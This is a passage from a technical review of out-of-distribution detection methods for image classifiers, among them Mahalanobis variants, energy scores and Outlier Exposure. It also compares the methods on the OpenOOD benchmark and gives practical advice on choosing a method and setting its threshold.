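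Under this tuning, ODIN's detection rate fell from 86.6% to 40.3%, and the full Mahalanobis method's rate fell from 96.4% to 75.8%. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, the Mahalanobis rate on house numbers fell from 91.9% to 41.9%, and ODIN's fell to 12.2%, below MSP's 20.3%. The tuning mattered much less for a CIFAR-10 network tested on TinyImageNet, where the Mahalanobis rate fell from 97.1% to 95.5%.

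Lee and colleagues write that their method, tuned on adversarial images, outperforms ODIN tuned on real OOD images. This is true of 15 of their 18 combinations of network and datasets. The three exceptions all use house numbers as the OOD set, and one of them appears in the table.

### Why the distance works, and why it fails on similar images

The assumption that all classes share the same covariance is implausible. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) point out that a softmax classifier separates classes mostly by angle. Its features therefore spread outwards from the origin, with each class varying most along its own direction.

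To find out why the score works anyway, they split the features of a CIFAR-10 ResNet into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the training features vary along them. The squared distance is then a sum over directions,

$$\sum_d \frac{l_d^2}{\lambda_d}$$

where $l_d$ is the input's offset from the mean along direction $d$ and $\lambda_d$ is the variance of the training features along it. A classifier that used only the first 9 directions reached 94.1% accuracy, as good as with all 512, and one that used only the other 503 reached 20.5%. For detecting house numbers the order was reversed. The first 9 directions gave an AUROC of 88.1% and the other 503 gave 94.1%, slightly above the 93.9% of the full distance. A single Gaussian fitted to all training features, ignoring the classes, also reached 93.9%.

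Most of the method's success on this pair therefore comes from directions that hardly matter for classification, so it complements logit-based scores well. When Kamoi and Kobayashi added ODIN's score to the logistic regression of their class-free version, the AUROC rose from 74.1% to 86.3% on TinyImageNet images not used for tuning, with CIFAR-100 as the known classes. ODIN alone reached 68.2%.

The same low-variance directions hurt detection when the OOD images resemble the training data. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) studied such near-OOD pairs in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the two datasets differed in the 120 directions of highest variance but looked alike in the rest, which still contributed much of the total distance. The class-free distance, which was so effective on house numbers, had an AUROC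 of only 52.9% on this pair.

A simulation by Ren and colleagues shows how this noise makes OOD points harder to detect. They drew points with 1,024 features, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. On the first feature, the two known classes have means of −1 and 1, and the OOD points are centred on −3 and 3. The other 1,023 features have the same distribution for all points. An OOD point is typically 8 standard deviations from the nearest class mean on the first feature, which adds about 64 to its squared distance. But the other features add about 1,023 to every point's squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 45. A difference of 64 with that much spread in both groups should give an AUROC of about 83%, and they measured 83.1%.

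### Relative distance and normalised features

The repair that Ren and colleagues propose is the relative Mahalanobis distance. It fits one more Gaussian to all the training features without regard to class, and subtracts the distance $\mathrm{MD}_0$ to this background from the distance $\mathrm{MD}_c$ to each class:

$$\text{score}(x) = -\min_c\big(\mathrm{MD}_c(x) - \mathrm{MD}_0(x)\big)$$

In the simulation, the 1,023 uninformative features contribute almost equally to both distances, so they largely cancel. The first feature still separates the two distances because the background Gaussian is much wider along it than either class, and the AUROC rises to 100%. The method has no settings to tune.

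On real data the gains were smaller. For wide residual networks trained from scratch, the AUROC rose from 74.9% to 81.0% with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, and from 88.5% to 89.7% the other way round. MSP reached 80.1% and 89.3% on the same networks, so the repair did little more than match the simplest baseline. The repaired distance did slightly worse than the plain one on a vision transformer pre-trained on a large dataset and then fine-tuned on the known classes (93.1% against 94.4% with CIFAR-100 as ID). Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning removes most of the uninformative features, which leaves little to correct.

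In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) trace a different fault to the length of the feature vectors. If the features of a class really were Gaussian, with hundreds of dimensions, their lengths would be nearly the same. In many ImageNet networks, they vary widely both within and between classes. Long vectors tend to get large distances and short ones small distances, whether the image is ID or OOD, so an OOD image with a short feature vector is mistaken for ID. This explains why the method fails on plain black or single-colour images, which produce weak activations and therefore short vectors.

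Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distance. Over 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD sets, this lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. More than a point of that reduction came from one ResNet-50, trained with a contrastive loss, which went from 95.5% to 44.5%. FPR95 rose by two to three points for three networks, two of which were vision transformers whose feature lengths were already close to what a Gaussian predicts. Müller and Hein also ran 17 tests with simple synthetic images, counting a test as failed if FPR95 exceeded 10%. Three networks failed 5, 10 and 14 of these tests without normalisation, and none with it.

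The relative distance barely improved on the plain one in the same comparison, with an average FPR95 of 41.8%. Subtracting the background can remove useful evidence along with the noise, since Kamoi and Kobayashi found the signal for house numbers in low-variance directions. On one ConvNeXt network, the relative distance lowered FPR95 from 30.3% to 28.1% on NINCO, a set of objects from outside the ImageNet classes, but raised it from 30.4% to 33.2% on textures. On two other networks, it lowered FPR95 on both sets.

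*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) recomputes the covariance for each input and reports that the average near-OOD AUROC of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR rose from 68.8% to 79.8%.

### Outlier Exposure

All of these scores take the network as it is. Hendrycks and colleagues instead fine-tune it on a large auxiliary set of outliers, images that belong to none of the known classes. The loss is the usual cross-entropy on labelled ID images plus a second term on the outliers $x'$:

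$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

$K$ is the number of classes, and $\lambda$ is 0.5 for images and 1 for text. The second term is smallest when all $K$ probabilities are equal. With three classes, it is 3.08 for an outlier with probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, and 1.10 for one with three equal probabilities. Its slope with respect to logit $k$ is $p_k - 1/K$, so a training step lowers the logits of classes with probability above $1/K$ and raises those of classes below it. The detection score at test time is still MSP, so it needs no extra computation.

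The table shows the effect of fine-tuning, which lasted ten epochs for the wide residual networks used on CIFAR and five for the ResNet-18 used on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

| Known classes | OOD test images | AUROC before (%) | AUROC after (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | Average of 8 sets | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9 | 93.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Average of 8 sets | 73.1 | 87.9 |
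| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 64.7 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4 | 75.7 |
| Places365 | Average of 8 sets | 66.5 | 90.6 |
| Places365 | 69 other kinds of scene | 61.5 | 63.1 |

Much of the large average improvement comes from tests on synthetic images. For CIFAR-100, the AUROC rose by an average of 22 points over three sets of noise and computer-drawn blobs, and by 10 points over the five sets of real photographs. It barely changed on the two hardest pairs, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 and known scenes against new ones. Users who expect new classes to look much like the known ones therefore can't assume they will get the average improvement.

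Fine-tuning with outliers raised the CIFAR-10 network's error rate only slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training from scratch with outliers took longer, but the resulting network had a lower error rate of 4.26% and detected OOD images better than the fine-tuned one.

### Energy fine-tuning

Like ordinary cross-entropy, the outlier term controls only the gaps between logits and not their overall level, on which the energy score depends. Liu and colleagues therefore propose a term that acts on the free energy $E(x)$ directly. (Free energy is minus the energy score, so ID inputs should have *low* values.) They add it to the cross-entropy with a weight of 0.1:

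$$L_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x'))^2\big]$$

The first part penalises ID images whose energy is above the margin $m_{\text{in}}$, and the second penalises outliers whose energy is below $m_{\text{out}}$. $m_{\text{in}}$ must be lower than $m_{\text{out}}$ to open a gap between their energies.

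The main text of the paper swaps the candidate values for $m_{\text{in}}$ and $m_{\text{out}}$, listing −3, −5 and −7 for $m_{\text{in}}$ and −15, −19, −23 and −27 for $m_{\text{out}}$. Its Appendix B reports the best $m_{\text{in}}$ as −23 for CIFAR-10 and −27 for CIFAR-100, with $m_{\text{out}}$ at −5 for both, which is the order the loss requires. Anyone who copies the ranges from the main text will train with a loss term that has almost no effect. For an ID image with an energy of −11.19 and an outlier with an energy of −7.11, setting $m_{\text{in}}=-23$ and $m_{\text{out}}=-5$ gives penalties of about 139 and 4.5, and training pushes their energies apart. If the two values are swapped, both penalties are zero.

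Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of fine-tuning on the same wide residual networks and the same outliers, averaging over six OOD sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 FPR95 (%) | CIFAR-10 test error (%) | CIFAR-100 FPR95 (%) | CIFAR-100 test error (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Energy score, no fine-tuning | 33.0 | 5.16 | 73.6 | 24.04 |
| Outlier Exposure | 8.5 | 5.32 | 58.1 | 24.30 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 3.3 | 4.87 | 47.6 | 24.58 |

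Energy fine-tuning did better than Outlier Exposure on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, more than half of its 10.5-point lead came from house-number images, where FPR95 was 29.0%, compared with 65.9% for Outlier Exposure. Its lead on the other five sets averaged about 5 points. The table covers only one fine-tuning run per network, so it doesn't show how much the results vary between runs. The two methods also differ in both score and loss. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that networks trained with Outlier Exposure detect OOD images better when the score is the outlier term of the loss, which takes every class probability into account, so using MSP may understate how well their method works.

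A good post-hoc score can beat extra training on outliers. In the same tests, the Mahalanobis distance, computed on the last features of the CIFAR-100 network without this extra training, had an average FPR95 of 54.0%, lower than Outlier Exposure's 58.1%.

### Choosing the outliers and keeping them separate

The easiest outliers to make are distorted copies of the training images. Hendrycks and colleagues added noise to ID images, but the network quickly memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and became no better at detecting other outliers. Images from a generative network trained to produce examples near the classifier's decision boundary raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 88.1% to 89.6%. Fine-tuning the same classifier on real photographs raised it to 97.2%.

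The variety of the outliers matters more than their number. When the outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier came from 10 classes of CIFAR-100, the average AUPR (with OOD as the positive class) was 78.5%. With 30 classes it was 85.1%, and adding more classes hardly raised it. Using only 50,000 images from a collection of 80 million made almost no difference. The outliers also don't need to resemble the OOD inputs expected in use. For example, training with natural photographs as outliers helped a house-number classifier detect icons. But if the outliers are too easy to tell from the ID data, the network can reduce the loss by learning a shortcut. In the text experiments, detection improved when the outliers were made more like the ID text.

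In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) found that 256 random images can be enough outlier examples for a simpler task, in which one class is normal and everything else is an anomaly. They needed more when the normal data covered many classes, as it does for most classifiers. Random photographs did little to help find manufacturing defects, which are far subtler than a change of object.

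For a fair test, the training outliers must not include any of the OOD test data, or the test will measure how well the network recognises data it was trained on. Hendrycks and colleagues took the outliers for their CIFAR networks from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, and removed every image that also appears in CIFAR. They chose $\lambda$ using a separate group of images, such as noise, jigsaws of shuffled patches and photographs with inverted colours, so that the test sets influenced neither the training nor the settings.

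Removing individual images from the outlier set is a weaker safeguard than removing whole classes. 80 Million Tiny Images contains the results of searches for some 75,000 nouns, so it probably still held other pictures of apples and roses, which are CIFAR-100 classes. The CIFAR-10 network's AUROC of 93.3% against CIFAR-100 may therefore partly reflect exposure to those classes. A stricter test would exclude all CIFAR-100 classes from the outliers. The outliers also need to exclude the known classes, or the loss will train the network to make uncertain predictions on images it should recognise.

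The collection has been offline since mid-2020, when its creators at MIT and New York University withdrew it and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies, as VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports. Science Foundation Ireland's *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020) credits the withdrawal to research by Abeba Birhane, then a doctoral student, who had found slurs among the labels. The creators said in a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020) that the collection was too large, and its pictures too small, for people to clean it reliably by hand. Liu and colleagues used the same collection, so nobody can now properly repeat either set of CIFAR experiments with the original outliers. Anyone building a detector this way needs a substitute, and the results on variety suggest that tens of thousands of images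 from many different classes would be a reasonable start.

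## Testing a detector and choosing a method

Most of the results so far come from researchers who introduced a method and chose their own networks, OOD images and tuning data. Zhang and colleagues ran about 40 methods under one set of rules in OpenOOD v1.5, and several lost the lead they had in their original papers.

### How OpenOOD v1.5 tests a detector

The benchmark uses separate OOD images for training, tuning and testing, and no class appears in more than one of these groups. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the groups are:

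| Purpose | OOD images |
|---|---|
| Training, for methods that use outliers | 597 ImageNet classes, none of them in TinyImageNet or related to a CIFAR class |
| Tuning | 1,000 images from 20 TinyImageNet classes |
| Near-OOD test | CIFAR-100 and the other TinyImageNet classes |
| Far-OOD test | MNIST digits, house numbers, textures and Places365 scenes |

Zhang and colleagues trained each network three times and reported the average and standard deviation. Results can vary widely between runs. For example, OpenGAN, which trains a generative network on the classifier's features, averaged a far-OOD AUROC of 54.6% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 15.5 points. For ImageNet-1K, the full set of 1,000 ImageNet classes, they instead used publicly available networks without repeated training, so small differences between methods there may not hold for another network of the same design.

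The terms near-OOD and far-OOD have no fixed meaning. In the 2022 version of the benchmark, Yang and colleagues called a test set near-OOD if only its classes differed from the training data, and far-OOD if the style of image clearly differed too. Zhang and colleagues grouped the CIFAR test sets similarly, by content. ImageNet's classes are too varied for that, so they grouped its test sets by how well existing detectors did on them, and labelled the harder sets near-OOD. Near-OOD detection on ImageNet is therefore harder than far-OOD detection by definition.

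These rules correct several faults in earlier tests. Liang et al. and Lee et al. tuned their methods on images from the same source as the test images. Other tests used shrunken LSUN and TinyImageNet images with obvious resizing artifacts, so a detector could flag them from the artifacts alone. In the 2022 version of OpenOOD, the outlier classes used for training overlapped with the test classes, which gave methods such as Outlier Exposure an unfair advantage.

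The CIFAR benchmarks still have a weakness, because the tuning images and one of the two near-OOD test sets both come from TinyImageNet. The classes differ, but a method may benefit from tuning on the same kind of picture as the test images.

### Results under common rules

The table gives near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC in percent. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The network is ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K and ResNet-18 for the other datasets.

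| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| ODIN | 82.9 / 88.0 | 79.9 / 79.3 | 80.3 / 91.7 | 74.8 / 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 / 89.7 | 58.7 / 69.4 | 61.9 / 74.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 / 92.2 | 80.2 / 82.9 | 82.6 / 88.1 | 77.0 / 86.4 |
| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
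| Outlier Exposure | 94.8 / 96.0 | 88.3 / 81.4 | 84.8 / 89.0 | not tested |

On near-OOD images, energy scored within a point of MSP on all four benchmarks, and ODIN was worse than MSP on all four. On the far-OOD images of ImageNet-1K, energy and ODIN both beat MSP by about 4 points. The plain Mahalanobis distance was worse than MSP in every case.

Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much each rule change contributed, but the original papers suggest possible explanations. ODIN had gained most on cropped or shrunken images, with settings tuned for each OOD set. The full Mahalanobis method had learned its layer weights from OOD images. On near-OOD images, the benchmark's multi-layer version reached only 60.4% for CIFAR-10 and 46.3% for CIFAR-100, which is worse than chance. Energy's result is less surprising, because it had originally beaten MSP by only one point of AUROC on CIFAR-10.

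Outlier Exposure did best on near-OOD images wherever Zhang and colleagues tested it, but its training outliers for CIFAR come from ImageNet, as do the TinyImageNet test images. Zhang and colleagues attribute its CIFAR-100 result to this similarity. Its scores fit that explanation, as they were 8 points above MSP's on near-OOD images but below the relative Mahalanobis distance's on far-OOD images. In the original Outlier Exposure paper, the method hardly changed the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. If the same happened in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the AUROC on TinyImageNet must have risen by about 16 points to produce the average gain of 8.

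Outlier Exposure doesn't always gain much when its training outliers share a source with the OOD test data, and it can gain more when they don't. For ImageNet-200, the training outliers were the other 800 ImageNet classes, and one near-OOD set came from the larger ImageNet-21K collection, yet Outlier Exposure gained only 1.5 points there. On CIFAR-10, it gained 5 points on the far-OOD sets, which include digits and textures.

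No method led on every benchmark. ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer before computing the energy score. It had the best far-OOD result on ImageNet-1K (95.7%) but reached only 78.5% on CIFAR-10, well below MSP.

### Accepting familiar objects that look different

A detector that flags every blurred photograph of a known object may be of little use. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a full-spectrum test, in which the detector has to accept covariate-shifted images of known classes as well as ordinary ones. They kept the same OOD images and added known-class images from ImageNet-C, which has blur, noise and other corruptions; ImageNet-R, which changes the style; and ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set.

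On ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD AUROC of most methods fell by more than 10 points. MSP's AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near-OOD images and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far-OOD images. MOS, which trains the classifier on groups of related classes, had the smallest near-OOD drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%. The classifier's accuracy also fell, from 76.2% on ordinary images to 54.4% on the combined set, so some of the extra false alarms may still be useful to someone who wants unreliable predictions checked.

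Training on outliers can make the classifier less robust. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the benchmark's outliers, and it was more than 10% less accurate on covariate-shifted images than a normally trained network. Data augmentation seems safer. AugMix, which blends training images with distorted copies of themselves, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 78.2% to 82.2% in the standard test. In the full-spectrum test, it raised the AUROC of SHE, which compares features with a stored pattern for each class, from 61.2% to 69.7%.

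Zhang and colleagues also tested two models pre-trained on much larger collections. CLIP learned to match images with captions and can classify from class names alone. For DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled images, they trained only a linear classifier on its features. They compared both with an ordinary supervised network, using vision transformers of the same size and scoring with MSP and the top logit. DINOv2 beat the supervised network in every OOD test, standard and full-spectrum. CLIP was much better on far-OOD images, but its near-OOD results were mixed. Their pre-training data may have included the "unknown" classes, so the test measures how well a detector identifies classes outside the user's list, not whether the images are new to the network.

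### Rankings change with the network

Several 2026 papers show that a method's success on one network is a poor predictor of its success on another. *CORE* compares 17 scores on five combinations of network and dataset, averaging AUROC over eight OOD sets for each combination. The table shows some of these scores. ViT and Swin are transformers, k-NN is the distance to a nearby training image in feature space, and GradNorm uses the size of a gradient.

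| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Swin-B, ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MSP | 78.2 | 74.4 | 78.8 | 79.9 | 85.0 |
| Energy | 80.3 | 77.2 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 84.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 66.3 | 77.5 | 63.6 | 77.2 | 87.9 |
| Mahalanobis, normalised features | 81.1 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 84.1 | 89.3 |
| k-NN | 81.5 | 80.8 | 73.0 | 44.8 | 83.6 |
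| ASH | 80.8 | 77.4 | 83.7 | 36.8 | 53.4 |
| GradNorm | 70.3 | 50.2 | 81.7 | 51.8 | 39.3 |
| CORE | 82.1 | 80.8 | 86.7 | 84.3 | 90.7 |

CORE splits the features into a part along the predicted class's weight vector and a remainder. It measures how closely the remainder points in the usual direction for that class, puts this measure and the energy score on the same scale, and adds them. CORE has the highest average, 84.9%, but the comparison comes from its own paper. The normalised Mahalanobis distance's average of 83.6% is more persuasive because the paper includes that method as a competitor.

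The k-NN figure for ViT is partly due to a shortage of training images. All the ImageNet methods that need these images used about 1% of them, roughly 13 per class. With the full training set, k-NN rose from 44.8% to 77.8%, while CORE and the normalised Mahalanobis distance changed by less than a point.

Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace ASH's failure to a different cause, negative activations. One version of ASH keeps the largest activations and multiplies them by $e^r$, where $r$ is the sum of all activations divided by the sum of those it keeps. If it keeps the top two of four activations, then for 4, 2, 1 and 1, $r$ is 8/6 and the factor is 3.8. For 4, 2, −3 and −5, $r$ is −2/6 and the factor is 0.72, so the step meant to amplify the activations shrinks them. A network with a ReLU before its last layer cannot produce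 negative activations there, but many newer networks can.

In tests on OpenOOD data, Guglielmo and Masana found that this version of ASH had an average AUROC of 89.7% on a ResNet-50 but only 22.7% on a ViT. Energy averaged 84.0% on the ResNet and 72.4% on the ViT. Their own method, RAS, sorts the activations and replaces each with the average training value at the same rank. It averaged 86.6% on the ResNet, slightly below ASH, but avoided ASH's collapse on the ViT, where it averaged 81.5%.

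*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) compared detection scores on a convolutional network trained from scratch and on a pre-trained, fine-tuned ViT. It used four sets of known classes from CIFAR and TinyImageNet, grouped the OOD sets as near, mid or far by their distance from the known classes in CLIP's feature space, and tested which scores were statistically tied for best. On the convolutional network, energy and the top logit were among the best for near-OOD images, while scores based on distances to classes, neighbours or decision boundaries led for mid- and far-OOD images. On the ViT, GradNorm and a score based on how well a compressed model reconstructs the features were consistently among the best.

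Pre-training and architecture changed together, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered. The OOD data also included shrunken LSUN pictures, which Zhang and colleagues exclude. GradNorm did well on this ViT but scored only 51.8% on the ImageNet ViT in *CORE*. The two studies used different known classes, measures and versions of GradNorm, so knowing that a network is a transformer isn't enough to choose a score for it.

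### A test on apple leaves

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) tested a more specialised classifier, a ResNet-18 that labels photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The OOD images came from public collections of cars, textures and flowers. The methods that train on outliers all used the same 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a set of pictures that ImageNet classifiers tend to misjudge with high confidence.

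| Method | Cars, AUROC (%) | Textures, AUROC (%) | Flowers, AUROC (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MSP | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 | 93.4 |
| Energy, no retraining | 51.6 | 77.7 | 40.4 | 93.4 |
| Separate yes/no output per class | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 | 94.2 |
| Outlier Exposure | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 | 93.6 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 | 92.3 |
| Extra "OOD" class | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 94.4 |

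Both scores that use the ordinary classifier were useless on cars, which a person would consider an easy case. The same network's features did contain some of the needed information, since a nearest-neighbour distance computed from them reached an AUROC of 81% on flowers. Shah's text gives MSP's AUROC on flowers as 58%, while the table gives 41.5%. Both figures are far below 81%, and they add up to almost 100%, as they would if one calculation had reversed the sign of the score.

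Shah treats the extra class as an upper bound and leaves it out of the ranking, arguing that users rarely have labelled OOD data from the start. But Outlier Exposure and energy fine-tuning used the same outliers, so anyone who can apply those methods could try an extra class too. How well it works depends on the test images. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It flagged bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

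Cars, textures and flowers look quite different from apple leaves, so the near-perfect result may not carry over to leaves of another crop or to a new disease. The rarer disease classes, which Shah removed from the dataset, would have made a harder and more relevant test.

### The objection that detectors measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues argue that failures like these are inherent in the approach. Softmax and energy scores measure a classifier's uncertainty about the known classes, and feature distances measure how unusual an input's features are, but neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

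To show this, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. It classified the known classes with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%. In another test, they used the OOD images themselves to choose which feature directions to include in the distance. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average over four ImageNet networks, but the best directions for one OOD set made detection worse on others.

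Even an accurate model of the training data would not solve the problem. In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, ID inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Ranking inputs by their true ID density treats 2 and −2 as equally unusual and gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Treating larger numbers as more suspicious gives 92.1%. If the OOD inputs were centred on −2 instead, that rule's AUROC would fall to 7.9%, while ranking by density would still give 85.5%.

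The example also suggests a reply to the objection. No score can be best for every kind of OOD input, so a detector built without OOD data has to rely on a stand-in, such as distance from the training data or the classifier's uncertainty. In the benchmarks, these stand-ins often work well on far-OOD images, which Li and colleagues don't deny. Their estimate of the errors that no feature-based method can avoid may also be too high, because it comes from a linear classifier trained to separate ID from OOD features in the last layer. A nonlinear method, or one that uses earlier layers, might do better. The dog example is harder to answer, because no score computed from a network's features can recover a difference the network never learned.

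### Choosing a method

Choosing a method should start with a test set, because no published ranking is reliable for a new network. The test set should contain the hardest OOD inputs the user expects, such as new products or diseases that resemble the known ones. If retraining is possible, the user can also leave a few known classes out of training and test the detector on them. Any OOD data used for tuning should come from different classes than the OOD test data, and preferably from a different source.

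When only a frozen classifier is available, MSP and energy are the first scores to compare, since both need only the logits. ODIN is harder to justify because it is slower and beat energy in only one column of the OpenOOD table.

**If some training data is also available,** the Mahalanobis distance with normalised features is a good candidate, and a dozen or so images per class may be enough. The relative Mahalanobis distance and CORE are alternatives. On some networks, k-NN needs much more data to be reliable. ASH and similar methods are worth trying only if the activations before the last layer cannot be negative.

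**If relevant outliers are available and the classifier may be retrained,** energy fine-tuning, Outlier Exposure and an extra class for outliers are all worth comparing. Shah set the energy margins to the median energies of held-out ID images and outliers, which avoids copying margins from a network whose energies are on a different scale. Shah also needed a low learning rate, because a high one made Outlier Exposure push the classifier towards uniform predictions on ID images. The retrained classifier's accuracy needs checking on ordinary and covariate-shifted images.

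### Setting the threshold and noticing failure

The held-out ID images used to set the threshold should match those the detector will receive in use. *TriScore* states this assumption for its own calibration. If the detector has to accept blurred images or pictures from a second camera, the calibration set should include them, and it helps to check the false-alarm rate separately for each condition.

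Setting a threshold accurately takes more data when the target false alarm rate is lower. With 1,000 ID images and a target of 5%, the true rate will usually be between about 3.7% and 6.4%. With a target of 1%, only ten images fall below the threshold, and the true rate could be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. Any change to the classifier or the way it receives images requires a new threshold.

Several signs suggest that a detector is failing:

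- **The score ranks a test set worse than chance.** An AUROC well below 50%, like ASH's on ViT, means that the score is unsuitable for that network, and moving the threshold won't fix it.
- **Results change sharply with the calibration sample.** On Swin-B, k-NN's AUROC was 83.6% with 1% of the training data, 71.4% with 10% and 85.9% with all of it.
- **The share of flagged inputs drifts.** If a detector set to flag 5% of ID inputs starts flagging 20% of everything, either many OOD inputs are arriving or familiar ones have changed in appearance. Someone has to look at a sample of the flagged inputs to find out which.
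- **Accepted inputs turn out to be OOD.** Missed inputs raise no alarm, so the only way to find them is to check a random sample of what the detector accepts. If OOD inputs are rare, this sample has to be large.
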